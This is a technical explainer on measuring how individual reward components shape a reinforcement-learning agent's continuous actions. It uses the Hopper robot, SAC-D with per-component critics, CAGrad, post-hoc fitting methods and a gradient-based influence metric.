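# Measuring how much each reward component shapes an agent's actions

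## What it means for a reward component to shape an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At every time step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In robot control and driving, the action is continuous, meaning that it consists of real numbers such as joint torques, throttle or a steering angle. The reward in such tasks is often the sum of several reward components, such as a reward for progress, a penalty for energy use and a penalty for falling, but a standard algorithm receives only the total.

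That makes the behaviour hard to interpret. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing game in which the car swerves. The swerve may bring the car closer to the goal or avoid a crash penalty, and we can't tell which from the total reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on problems of this kind. The survey places reward decomposition, which keeps the components separate, among the methods that explain why an agent chose an action in a given state.

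### A robot with three reward components

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Its torso, thigh, leg and foot are joined by three hinges. According to the *Hopper* page of Gymnasium, the software library that distributes the task, the state consists of 11 numbers, which are the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. Each action consists of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The agent picks a new action every 0.008 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means the robot has fallen.

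With the default settings the reward at each step is

$$r = v + 1 - 0.001\,\|a\|^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, the 1 is a fixed bonus for staying up, and the last term is the control cost, a small multiple of the summed squares of the torques. The control cost can never exceed 0.003 per step, while the bonus is 1 per step, so a robot that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1000. Gymnasium lists 3800 as the task's reward threshold. To reach it in a full episode, the robot has to average about 2.8 metres per second to earn the remaining 2800.

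### Policies, Q-functions and critics

A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action or to a distribution over actions. For a robot like the Hopper, it is usually a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread for each torque. The policy has to account for more than the next reward, because a torque that gains speed now may cause a fall half a second later. Algorithms therefore maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the influence metric for reward components, sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 for the Hopper and seven other tasks, so a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for 37% of its size.

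The Q-function gives the expected discounted sum for a particular action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

In $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the action $a$ can be any action, including one the policy $\pi$ would never take, but $\pi$ chooses every action after it. For the Hopper, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot applies the torques $a$ for 0.008 seconds and then goes back to following $\pi$.

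Nobody can compute this function exactly for such a robot, so a second network, the critic, estimates it alongside the policy network, the actor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains actor-critic training on a similar simulated runner. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. It then draws batches of these records, typically 256 at a time, and moves the critic's estimate for each recorded action towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state and an action drawn from the current policy. Since the critic is differentiable in the action, the algorithm computes which small change in the torques would raise the estimated Q-value and shifts the policy in that direction. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm on soft actor-critic (SAC), which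 works this way.

The policy, then, depends on how the Q-value changes from one action to another. The critic only estimates that value, and Vernade and colleagues warn that critic updates with neural networks can diverge and that SAC has no convergence guarantees. Analyzing a critic therefore describes the estimates that trained the policy, which may differ from the robot's true expected return.

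A single Q-value explains very little about why an agent prefers an action. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this in slides for their paper, where one action has a Q-value of 243.7 and the alternative has 239.3. The agent prefers the first action because its value is higher, but the difference could come from more speed, a lower risk of falling, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other.

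### Why the Q-functions of the components add up

The way in is to give every component a Q-function of its own. Suppose that the reward is linear in its components,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a),$$

where the component weights $w_i$ are fixed numbers. For the Hopper they are 1 for forward progress, 1 for the bonus and 0.001 for the control cost, with $R_{\text{control}} = -\|a\|^2$. Let the component Q-function $Q_i^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted sum of $R_i$ alone, under the policy that the agent learned from the whole reward. Then

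$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_i w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$\phantom{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The second line reorders the sums and uses the linearity of expectation, which holds however strongly the components depend on one another. The weighted sum on the right is the composite Q-function. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that combining the components linearly is less restrictive than it seems, because each $R_i$ may be any non-linear function of state and action.

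The proof requires the same discount factor and the same policy in every term. The policy doesn't have to be a good one. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) derive the same identity for a policy that picks its actions at random.

The identity fails if each component has a separate learner that finds the best policy for that component alone. Each learner then computes its values as if it controlled all later actions, so the sum combines futures that cannot all happen. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the error to replacing the maximum of the sum with the sum of the separate maxima, which is never smaller. Their example has two goals, each of which ends the episode, and a third action that stays put. Suppose the goals are worth 10 and 8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One learner's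 value for staying put is 9, the discounted value of collecting its 10 on the next step, and the other's is 7.2. The sum of 16.2 is higher than the value of going to either goal, so the agent stays put. The values are the same at every later step, so it never collects either reward. Under one shared policy that heads for the larger goal, staying put is worth 9 + 0 = 9, less than the 10 for going there at once.

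The same thing happens in practice. In a maze game with fruit to collect, Laroche and colleagues watched an agent with separate learners walk to the middle of the maze and stand there until a ghost came close. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent next to a treasure kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the agent's Q-function for gold included gold it could still fetch if the episode continued, though it never went to fetch it.

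For the Hopper, the best policies for the control cost alone and for the bonus alone would not describe the robot that hops. The first applies no torque and lets the robot collapse, and the second gets no reward for moving forward.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that learners that evaluate the actions actually taken reach a globally optimal policy, while learners that each assume their own best action do not. Van Seijen and colleagues deliberately let each component assume its own best action, because the separate functions are easier to learn that way, and their agent played the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* at an above-human level. This approach is reasonable when the goal is a high score, but it is poorly suited to explaining why the agent acted, because the component values then describe behaviour that never occurs. The remedy,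 described in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) for a robot that acts on camera images, is to update every component's estimate using the next action that maximises the sum of the components' values.

### A large value can have no influence

The size of a component's Q-function does not show how much that component shapes the robot's actions, even when the Q-function is correct. Suppose a Hopper runs at a steady 2.8 metres per second and never falls. At $\gamma=0.99$, the survival bonus of 1 per step contributes $1/(1-0.99)=100$ units of value (the 1000-step limit hardly matters at this discount). Forward progress contributes 280, and the control cost subtracts at most 0.3.

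Suppose that in some mid-stride state every available torque leaves the robot equally safe. The bonus is then worth 100 whatever the robot does. Adding 100 to the Q-value of every action doesn't change their ranking, so the bonus can't affect which action is best. The control cost can, even though it is worth at most 0.3, because it varies with the action. Full torque at all three hinges lowers that step's reward by 0.003 compared with no torque.

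The comparison changes when the robot is tipping forward and one torque would save it while another would lead to a fall ten steps later. The bonus is worth 100 after the first torque and 9.6 after the second, a difference of 90, which is far more than the control cost could contribute. A fall also cuts off all later forward reward. If the robot keeps its speed until it falls, the forward component drops from 280 to about 27, a difference of 253. For a fast Hopper, the forward reward therefore strongly favours staying upright even without the bonus. For one moving at 0.5 metres per second, the forward difference is only 45, so the bonus favours staying upright more strongly than the forward reward does.

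MacGlashan and colleagues used a version of the Hopper in which the robot received the same bonus on every step, even the one on which it fell. According to Gymnasium, the task worked this way until version 5. Actions could change the total bonus only by changing how long the episode lasted. A constant in the reward can therefore affect the choice of action when some actions can end the episode sooner. Adding the same constant to the Q-values of all actions in a state never affects the choice.

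MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an invented example that has three components and a two-dimensional action. One component contributes a large value but has little influence because its Q-function is almost flat across the actions. Another component's Q-function has a clear peak, but its influence is also low because a stronger component outweighs it.

### Three questions about the same component

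To ask how much a component shapes an action can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One way to measure how a component affects the action in a given state is to keep the value estimates fixed, subtract $w_iQ_i^\pi$ from the composite Q-function, and find the action that is now best. The policy followed after that action stays the same. For the Hopper, removing forward progress gives the torque that, applied for 0.008 seconds, best serves the bonus and the control cost, assuming the robot then resumes hopping.

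A designer who is thinking of deleting a component from the reward wants to know how the policy would differ if the agent had trained without it. A Hopper trained without the forward component gains nothing by hopping, so its best policy is to stay upright for the whole episode with as little torque as possible. None of the hopping robot's component Q-functions describes that behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Component predictions hold only for the single learned policy, and changing the weights does not show what to expect after the agent is retrained.

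A reward component can also shape actions by affecting how the agent learns. In a task where a two-legged robot has to walk over obstacles, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the penalty for falling dominated early training. A random policy falls far more often than it walks, so agents could settle into standing still. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over a million training steps. Over ten trials, forward progress in the first 200,000 steps was clearly higher than with a constant weight. They also report that their algorithm eventually finds good policies on this task without such tuning. The penalty's early dominance therefore affected how soon the robot learned to walk, and a measurement on the finished policy could easily miss it.

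The designer's question has a formal answer, which MacGlashan and colleagues call optimal influence. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the whole reward, and let

$$\pi^*_{\neg i}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i}w_jR_j(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

be the optimal policy for the reward without component $i$. The optimal influence of component $i$ in state $s$ is the distance between the two actions:

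$$\mathcal{I}^*_i(s)=\big\|\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\big\|_2 .$$

The norm is the Euclidean length, so the result has the same units as the action. For the Hopper, it ranges from 0, when both policies apply the same torques, to $2\sqrt{3}\approx 3.46$, when they apply opposite limits for all three torques. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest using a distance between probability distributions for discrete actions.

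If several policies are optimal under the reduced reward, the distance depends on which one is chosen. For instance, when only the bonus is left, every policy that never falls is equally good. The definition also compares actions in a single state $s$, which the reduced policy might never visit. A robot that learned only to stand has no experience of mid-flight, so its network's output there may mean little.

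The larger obstacle is that optimal influence requires training an optimal policy for the full reward and another with each component left out. That takes four training runs for the Hopper and ten for a task with nine components, and none is guaranteed to reach the optimum. To reduce the amount of training, MacGlashan and colleagues keep the learned component Q-functions fixed and take a single small step along the slope of the Q-function instead of finding the best action. The result measures how a component influences the current action, but only approximates the effect of leaving that component out of training.

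## Splitting the reward and learning one value function per component

The small-step calculation needs a Q-function for every component, but a standard agent learns only one, for the total reward. MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for changing this that fits most actor-critic algorithms:

1. Give the critic network one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, but on that component's reward instead of the total.
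3. To improve the policy, multiply the outputs by the component weights, add them up and carry on as the original algorithm would.

For the Hopper, the critic still takes the state and three torques, but it returns separate values for forward progress, the survival bonus and the control cost. Only the third step uses the weights, so a designer can change a weight during training without changing what the critic has to predict. This made it possible to raise the falling penalty gradually in the obstacle task.

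This method suits algorithms that learn Q-functions. An algorithm such as PPO, which improves the policy from observed returns, can also learn one value function per component, but those functions usually depend only on the state, so they have no gradient with respect to the action.

### Exposing the reward terms

The first step is to get the component rewards from the environment. In the eight simulated tasks that MacGlashan and colleagues used, the code already computed each term before adding them up, so they only had to make it return the terms along with the sum. Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, has nine components: a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, two penalties for engine use, and five shaping rewards, which guide the agent towards good behaviour before it lands. The shaping rewards depend on the craft's angle, position and velocity, and on each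 leg's contact with the ground.

A reward that multiplies speed by a score for upright posture can't be split into a speed term plus a posture term, although the product can serve as one component. *RAISE* (2026), which presents a method for explaining robots that have learned to withstand disturbances, lists sparse rewards and black-box reward models among the difficult cases. It suggests training extra critics on signals that the designer can measure, such as collisions or torque. But the agent never optimised those signals, so an explanation based on them may not match its actual objective.

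### Soft actor-critic with one output per component

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor-critic and called the result SAC-D. Ordinary SAC trains two critics and keeps a slowly updated copy of each, called a target network. For a recorded reward $r$, next state $s'$ and newly drawn action $a'$, both critics have the target

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j\in\{1,2\}} Q(s',a';\bar\theta_j) - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big),$$

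where $\bar\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of target network $j$. The last term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. When the policy spreads its choices over many actions, the density $\pi(a'|s')$ is low and $-\log\pi(a'|s')$ is high. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

SAC-D treats the entropy bonus as one more component, so the Hopper's critic has four outputs. Expanding the target gives this component a reward of $-\gamma\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$, but the paper's text and algorithm both have $+\gamma\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$. With a plus sign, more randomness would lower the critic's value estimates while the policy update still rewarded it. This is probably a misprint, since SAC-D performs about as well as SAC on most tasks, but code based on the printed algorithm needs a minus sign there.

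Each component then has its own target,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a';\bar\theta_j),$$

where $r_i$ is that component's reward. If the episode ended at this step, there is no future to add and the target is $r_i$ alone. Every component uses the same $a'$, so all the values describe one shared policy. The sum includes the entropy output, so the designer's own components don't account for everything the policy maximises.

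### Taking every target from the same critic

SAC uses the lower of two value estimates because training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values, including overestimated ones. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simplest way to extend this to multiple components, taking the lower estimate separately for each one, works poorly.

Suppose one target network predicts 280 for the Hopper's forward progress and 90 for the bonus, while the other predicts 265 and 100. Their totals are 370 and 365. Taking the lower prediction for each component gives 265 and 90, for a total of 355, which is less than either network's total. With more components, there are more chances for the lower predictions to come from different networks, and the underestimate can grow.

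SAC-D instead compares the weighted totals and takes all the component targets from the network with the lower total. In the example, the targets use 265 and 100. The policy is trained on the total, so overestimation harms it through the total. Using one network also keeps the component values consistent with each other, since they all come from the same predictions.

### When the components' errors conflict

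SAC-D's outputs share their hidden layers, but each output has its own loss, which is its squared prediction error. A change to the shared layers that reduces one component's loss can increase another's. The gradients involved are the slopes of the losses with respect to the network's parameters, not the action gradients used to compute influence.

A network with two shared parameters can show the conflict. Suppose the gradient of the first component's loss is $(10, 0)$ and that of the second is $(-1, 1)$. Their average is $(4.5, 0.5)$, which mostly follows the first gradient because that gradient is larger. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction from the average, which reduces the first loss. This increases the second loss, because the inner product of the average with the second gradient is negative ($-4$).

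Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one network on several tasks, reduces this problem by reweighting the gradients. MacGlashan and colleagues treat each component as a task. With $g_i$ for the gradient of component $i$'s loss and $g_0$ for the plain average over all $m+1$ components, CAGrad looks for the weights $u_i$ that minimise

$$g_u\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_u\|,\qquad g_u=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}u_i\,g_i .$$

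MacGlashan and colleagues set the constant $c$ to 0.5. A component whose gradient is large and conflicts with the others tends to get a small weight. The weights $u_i$ affect only how the critic learns and are separate from the component weights $w_i$ in the reward. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, each step improves the worst-performing component as much as possible, and training still converges to a minimum of the original loss.

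### How SAC-D performed

Learning several predictions is harder than learning one, so the decomposition could make the agent worse. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with three versions of SAC-D on eight tasks, with ten trials per task. The tasks were Lunar Lander, two versions of a walking task called Bipedal Walker, and one task for each of five simulated bodies (Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). All versions used previously published SAC settings.

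The naive version, which took the lower estimate for each component separately and did not use CAGrad, scored clearly below SAC across the eight tasks. The version with both fixes scored slightly above SAC overall, though its scores varied more. It did much better than SAC on the obstacle version of Bipedal Walker. Separate machines collected the data and trained the networks, so a difference in timing might have explained the gain. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with one training step per environment step, and SAC-D with CAGrad still scored higher after a million steps. They suggest that predicting the components may sometimes help the network learn, but make no strong claim about when it will.

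The version with the twin-critic repair but without CAGrad performed about as well as SAC, or slightly worse, on every task except Ant, where it did much worse than all the others. Ant is a four-legged robot, and even an untrained policy rarely makes it fail in a way that ends the episode. The stored data therefore contains very few final steps, and the critic predicts their values badly. For a survival bonus of 1 per step, the critic predicts about 100, but the target on a final step is 1. Half the squared error is about 4900, so one such step can dominate a batch.

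SAC trains on the same final steps, but MacGlashan and colleagues think it may suffer less because the components partly cancel in the total. When an episode ends, the agent loses future forward reward but also avoids future control costs. To test this explanation, they trained both algorithms on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both did better, the gap between them shrank considerably, and SAC-D's critic loss fell. These results support the explanation and suggest that a designer may be able to do without CAGrad by changing the termination rule or collecting more examples of failure. In the original task, CAGrad gave lower weights to the components with larger losses, which is probably how it kept training stable.

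That stability comes with much slower training. On the obstacle task, SAC ran 174 training steps a second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26, so a million steps take about 1.6, 2 and 10.7 hours respectively. Most of the slowdown comes from solving an extra minimisation problem at every step. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for this, so a faster one might help. It makes sense to try SAC-D without CAGrad first and watch the loss of each component, particularly on tasks where episodes rarely end early.

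These results date from 2022 and come from small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on simulated tasks with at most nine reward components.

### One shared network or separate critics

More recent work has used component critics on real robots and with other network designs. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) keeps the shared network. One policy moves a robot arm, another opens and closes its gripper, and a single critic evaluates their combined actions. The critic has one output for completing the task and another for grasping, each with its own training target. Both policies maximise weighted combinations of these outputs.

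*RAISE* instead trains a separate critic for each component, arguing that shared hidden layers might keep the network from learning each component's values independently and so weaken the explanation of each one. The concern is reasonable, but *RAISE* leaves testing it to future work. A more practical argument is that separate critics share no parameters, so a large error in one component's loss can't disturb the others, and CAGrad has no conflict to resolve. Separate critics wouldn't remove the underlying problem in Ant, though, because each one would still be trained on very few final steps.

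Training separate critics takes longer as the number of components grows. *RAISE* timed them with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action rather than a distribution. On the Hopper, 10,000 training iterations took 20.19 seconds with one component and 30.25 seconds with three, or about 5 seconds for each added critic. If that trend continued, Lunar Lander's nine components would take about three times as long as one. Updating the critics in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the amount of computation. With four reward components and the entropy output, SAC-D's shared network was only 18% slower than SAC, although the RAISE and SAC-D measurements used different algorithms and hardware.

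Another option is to give each component's Q-function only the parts of the action that affect that component. *SLAC* (2025) does this after using a simulator to learn a simplified action space for a real robot, in which each dimension controls one thing, such as the position of the robot's base. The Q-function for a navigation reward, for example, receives only the dimension that moves the base. This prevents the Q-function from picking up accidental correlations with other dimensions and makes the value easier to predict.

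The restriction makes the component's slope zero in every excluded dimension. If moving the arm makes the base harder to steer later, the navigation component will still show no influence on the arm, and the measurement will not reveal the mistake.

### Policies trained without component critics

Often the policy already exists and nobody wants to retrain it. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) fits the component values after training, without changing the policy. It is designed for programs that control network traffic, where operators cannot accept worse performance to get an explanation.

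They run the fixed policy in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, and store each component's reward at every step. For each recorded state and action, they compute the discounted sum of each component's later rewards, then train a new network to predict these sums from the state and action. This is ordinary supervised learning, with observed returns as targets rather than the critic's own estimates.

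A network trained only on the policy's own choices would learn little about other actions, so Patel and colleagues add runs that begin with an exploratory action. They also give the network the policy's internal representation of the state instead of the raw state, which makes the noisy returns easier to learn from.

They tested *CrystalBox* on two controllers. One picks the quality of a video stream from a fixed set of options. The other adjusts a continuous sending rate to avoid congestion, and its reward has components for throughput, delay and data loss. On network recordings held out from training, *CrystalBox* predicted every component more accurately than two methods that average over simulated futures, both for the actions the controllers chose and for alternatives. Its predictions took under 10 milliseconds, while the other methods took 50 to 250.

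Patel and colleagues also tried training the predictor and the congestion controller together by adding their losses. When they gave the policy's loss more weight, the policy came close to its normal quality but the predictions got worse. Giving the predictor's loss more weight made the policy worse without improving the predictions. They suspect that a changing policy adds too much noise to returns that are already noisy. SAC-D learns its policy and component values together, but it uses those values as the critic that trains the policy, whereas the controller in *CrystalBox* didn't need the predictor.

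Fitting values afterwards requires a simulator and works best when the agent receives informative rewards at every step, because rare rewards make the observed returns vary too much from run to run. The fitted values also differ slightly in meaning from SAC-D's. They estimate what actually happens after an action, which may not match what the critic predicted when it trained the policy. If that critic was wrong about the risk of falling, the fitted values could be correct and still fail to explain why the policy is so cautious.

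In some projects, the original code returns only the total reward, not its components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code. The model receives a description of the system and the Python function that computes the reward. It returns a new function that gives the components separately, along with a name for each one. If the new code fails to run, a second model suggests corrections and the first tries again.

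Their test case is a system of four connected water tanks, in which the agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep two of the tanks at target levels. The reward is

$$r_t=-\big[100\,e_{1,t}^2+100\,e_{2,t}^2+\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2\big],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the scaled errors in the two levels and $u$ is the scaled pump setting. The natural split has one component for each tank and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. Kim and colleagues then simulate the trained SAC agent forward from a chosen state and plot each component's reward over time. At one moment they examined, the plot showed the agent first reducing the error in the second tank and later bringing both errors down together. This method requires no retraining, but it produces a simulated future for one starting action rather than a Q-function that covers all actions.

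Kim and colleagues tested how well the language models sorted users' questions and wrote alternative control policies. They report no test of whether the rewritten reward components add up to the original reward. A simple check would be to run both functions on a few thousand recorded steps and compare the totals, allowing for rounding. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign, but somebody would still have to read the code, because swapping the names of the two tanks wouldn't change the total.

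### Checking the predictions against observed returns

The designer can check a component's Q-values by running the policy, recording that component's rewards, and computing their discounted sum from each step to the end of the episode. A single sum may differ from the Q-value by chance, but the average over many episodes should match it. If an episode stops at a time limit, the sum leaves out rewards that would have come later, so the comparison has to account for them.

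MacGlashan and colleagues made this comparison for an agent that had learned to land in Lunar Lander. Most component predictions matched the returns well, but near the end of the episode all the predictions went flat. This was wrong for the landing reward, because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving it. With a reward of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$, the correct value rises from about 79 to 100 over the last 25 steps, so even the best constant prediction would have a typical error of about 6.

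The critic couldn't do much better, because the craft was standing still and the network received the same input at every step, with nothing to indicate how close the reward was. MacGlashan and colleagues added a feature that counts the steps since the craft's horizontal, vertical and rotational velocities all fell below 0.001, and divided the count by 40 to keep it small.

To measure the improvement, they collected 2000 episodes from the existing policy and trained two new networks to predict the landing return, one with the extra feature and one without. They then compared the networks' predictions on the last 25 steps of 200 further episodes that ended in a successful landing. Adding the feature reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predictions and returns from 0.521 to 0.996.

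This is strong evidence that the missing information caused the flat predictions. It doesn't show whether the agent would land better with the feature, because the policy was the same in both cases. The fault would have been much harder to find from the total alone, because the other components' predictions were correctly flat.

Returns from running the policy test the Q-function only near the actions the policy takes. To test another action, the designer has to start a run with that action and then follow the policy, as Patel and colleagues do in their exploratory runs. Even then, a Q-function with small errors in its values can have large errors in its slopes, and influence depends on those slopes.

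Some errors are visible without any new runs. In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty can never be positive, so neither can its Q-value. MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless saw the crash prediction move back and forth across zero once the agent had learned to land. They corrected this in two ways. First, they capped the training target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\ r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big).$$

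MacGlashan and colleagues also added a loss of $0.5\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s,a)$ whenever the prediction was positive, which pushes it back down. With both constraints, the crash predictions stayed negative. The agent's performance didn't change, so the only gain in this case was that the values were easier to interpret. For the demonstration, they cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, the setting where the problem was most visible.

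The Hopper allows similar checks. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value of the survival bonus must lie between 0 and 100, and that of the unweighted control cost between −300 and 0. A prediction outside these limits is wrong, but one inside them may still be far from the observed return.

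## Computing influence from the action gradient of each component

Computing optimal influence requires comparing optimal policies. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid training these policies by making two approximations that use only the component Q-functions the agent has already learned.

### Replacing retraining with one step of policy improvement

Policy improvement is the part of training that uses the current policy's Q-function to choose better actions. In its purest form, it picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The first approximation replaces each optimal policy with a single step of this kind. Let $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}=Q^{\pi}-w_iQ^{\pi}_i$ be the composite Q-function without component $i$. In state $s$, let $a^{+}$ be the action with the highest value of $Q^{\pi}$, and let $a^{+}_{\neg i}$ be the action with the highest value of $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}$. Optimal influence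 then becomes the distance

$$\big\|a^{+}-a^{+}_{\neg i}\big\|_2 .$$

This distance is the removal effect, which is how far the best action moves when component $i$ is removed from the composite Q-function and all the learned values are held fixed.

If $\pi$ is optimal for the whole reward, $a^{+}$ is exact, because an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value. But $a^{+}_{\neg i}$ comes from only the first round of solving the reduced task. A full solution would evaluate the new policy, improve it again, and repeat until the actions stopped changing. Stopping after one round assumes that the first change of action resembles the final one.

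That assumption can fail when a better plan needs many coordinated actions. Suppose a spacecraft is penalized for using fuel, so it takes a slow, fuel-saving route to its landing pad. Without the penalty, the best policy might take a faster route that requires fifty engine firings in a row. One firing followed by a return to the old policy would only push the craft off course, so the best single action may stay the same. The removal effect is then close to zero, even though the craft takes the slow route because of the fuel penalty.

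### Replacing the maximum with a small step

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, finding the maximum also takes a lot of computation, and the result is sensitive to statistical noise. A critic learns from the actions in the agent's stored experience, so a search over all possible actions can land on one that the agent has hardly ever tried and whose value the critic overestimates. The slope at the policy's own action instead depends on a region where the critic usually has more data.

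The second approximation therefore replaces each maximisation with one small step uphill from the same starting action:

$$a^{+}\;\longrightarrow\;\bar a+\lambda\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a),$$

$$a^{+}_{\neg i}\;\longrightarrow\;\bar a+\lambda\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,\bar a).$$

Here $\bar a$ is a single action that represents the policy's choice in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The action gradient $\nabla_{\bar a}Q$ contains one slope per action dimension and points in the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest. Subtracting the second step from the first cancels $\bar a$ and leaves the influence metric:

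$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\|_2 .$$

This approximation assumes that the steepness of a Q-function at $\bar a$ indicates how far away its best action is. But the distance also depends on the curvature, so a Q-function with a steeper slope can have a closer peak than one with a gentler slope. The approximation also ignores the limits of the action range, so the small step may lead to a torque that the motor can't apply.

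Unlike optimal influence, gradient-based influence also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the two optimal policies and optimal influence unchanged, but it makes every slope ten times as steep, so gradient-based influence grows tenfold. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a sharper Q-function gives larger influence values, and they consider the raw values informative. They don't report their value of $\lambda$. Within one agent the value hardly matters, because the same $\lambda$ multiplies every component and cancels in fractional influence, each component's share of the total. Comparing raw influences between two agents requires the same $\lambda$ and the same reward scale.

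### The other components drop out of the formula

MacGlashan and colleagues leave the metric as a difference between two gradients. A further line of algebra, which does not appear in their paper, makes it simpler. Since the composite Q-function is a sum, every term except the one for component $i$ appears in both gradients and cancels:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\Big\|\sum_j w_j\nabla_{\bar a}Q_j^{\pi}-\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\nabla_{\bar a}Q_j^{\pi}\Big\|_2$$

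$$\phantom{I_i(s)}=\lambda\,\big\|w_i\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}\big\|_2=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\|\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\big\|_2 .$$

A component's influence is the steepness of its own Q-function at the chosen action, multiplied by the component's weight and the step size. At a fixed action, changing the other components' Q-functions does not alter this influence. The other components affect it indirectly by helping to train the policy, which determines both the action $\bar a$ and the future behaviour that $Q_i^\pi$ predicts. The metric measures how strongly a component pulls on the action, whether or not the others cancel that pull.

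The slope of a component's Q-function with respect to the action combines the action's effect on the component's current reward with its effect on the next state, and so on all later rewards. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) derives these two terms by differentiating the return for one draw of the environment's random noise. The first term is the slope of the immediate reward, and the second is $\gamma$ times the effect through the next state, including the effect on the policy's next action. Averaging over the noise gives the same split for an ordinary Q-function if the functions involved are smooth.

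This explains how the Hopper's constant bonus can have influence. Its immediate reward doesn't change with the action, so all of its influence comes through the next state. In the earlier example of the tipping robot, the bonus was worth 100 after one torque and 9.6 after another. If those torques differ by 1 unit, the average slope between them is about 90. The control cost has an immediate slope of $-0.002$ times the torque in each dimension, so the length of its immediate gradient is only 0.0035 when all three torques are at their limits.

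### An outweighed component can still have a large influence

The simplified formula conflicts with the explanation, in the caption of the metric's published illustration, that component 1 has low influence because component 2 outweighs it. The illustration is the invented example with three components and a two-dimensional action. MacGlashan and colleagues draw each Q-function as a contour map, with a dot for the action the policy selects. One arrow shows the gradient of the composite Q-function, and another shows the gradient without a given component. The line between the arrows' tips represents that component's influence.

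But that line is the gradient of component 1. Making component 2 ten times stronger would shift both arrow tips by the same amount and leave the line between them unchanged. If component 1 has low influence, its own Q-function must be fairly flat at the dot. Component 2 could cause this only indirectly, by drawing the policy to an action far from component 1's peak, where component 1's surface has levelled out.

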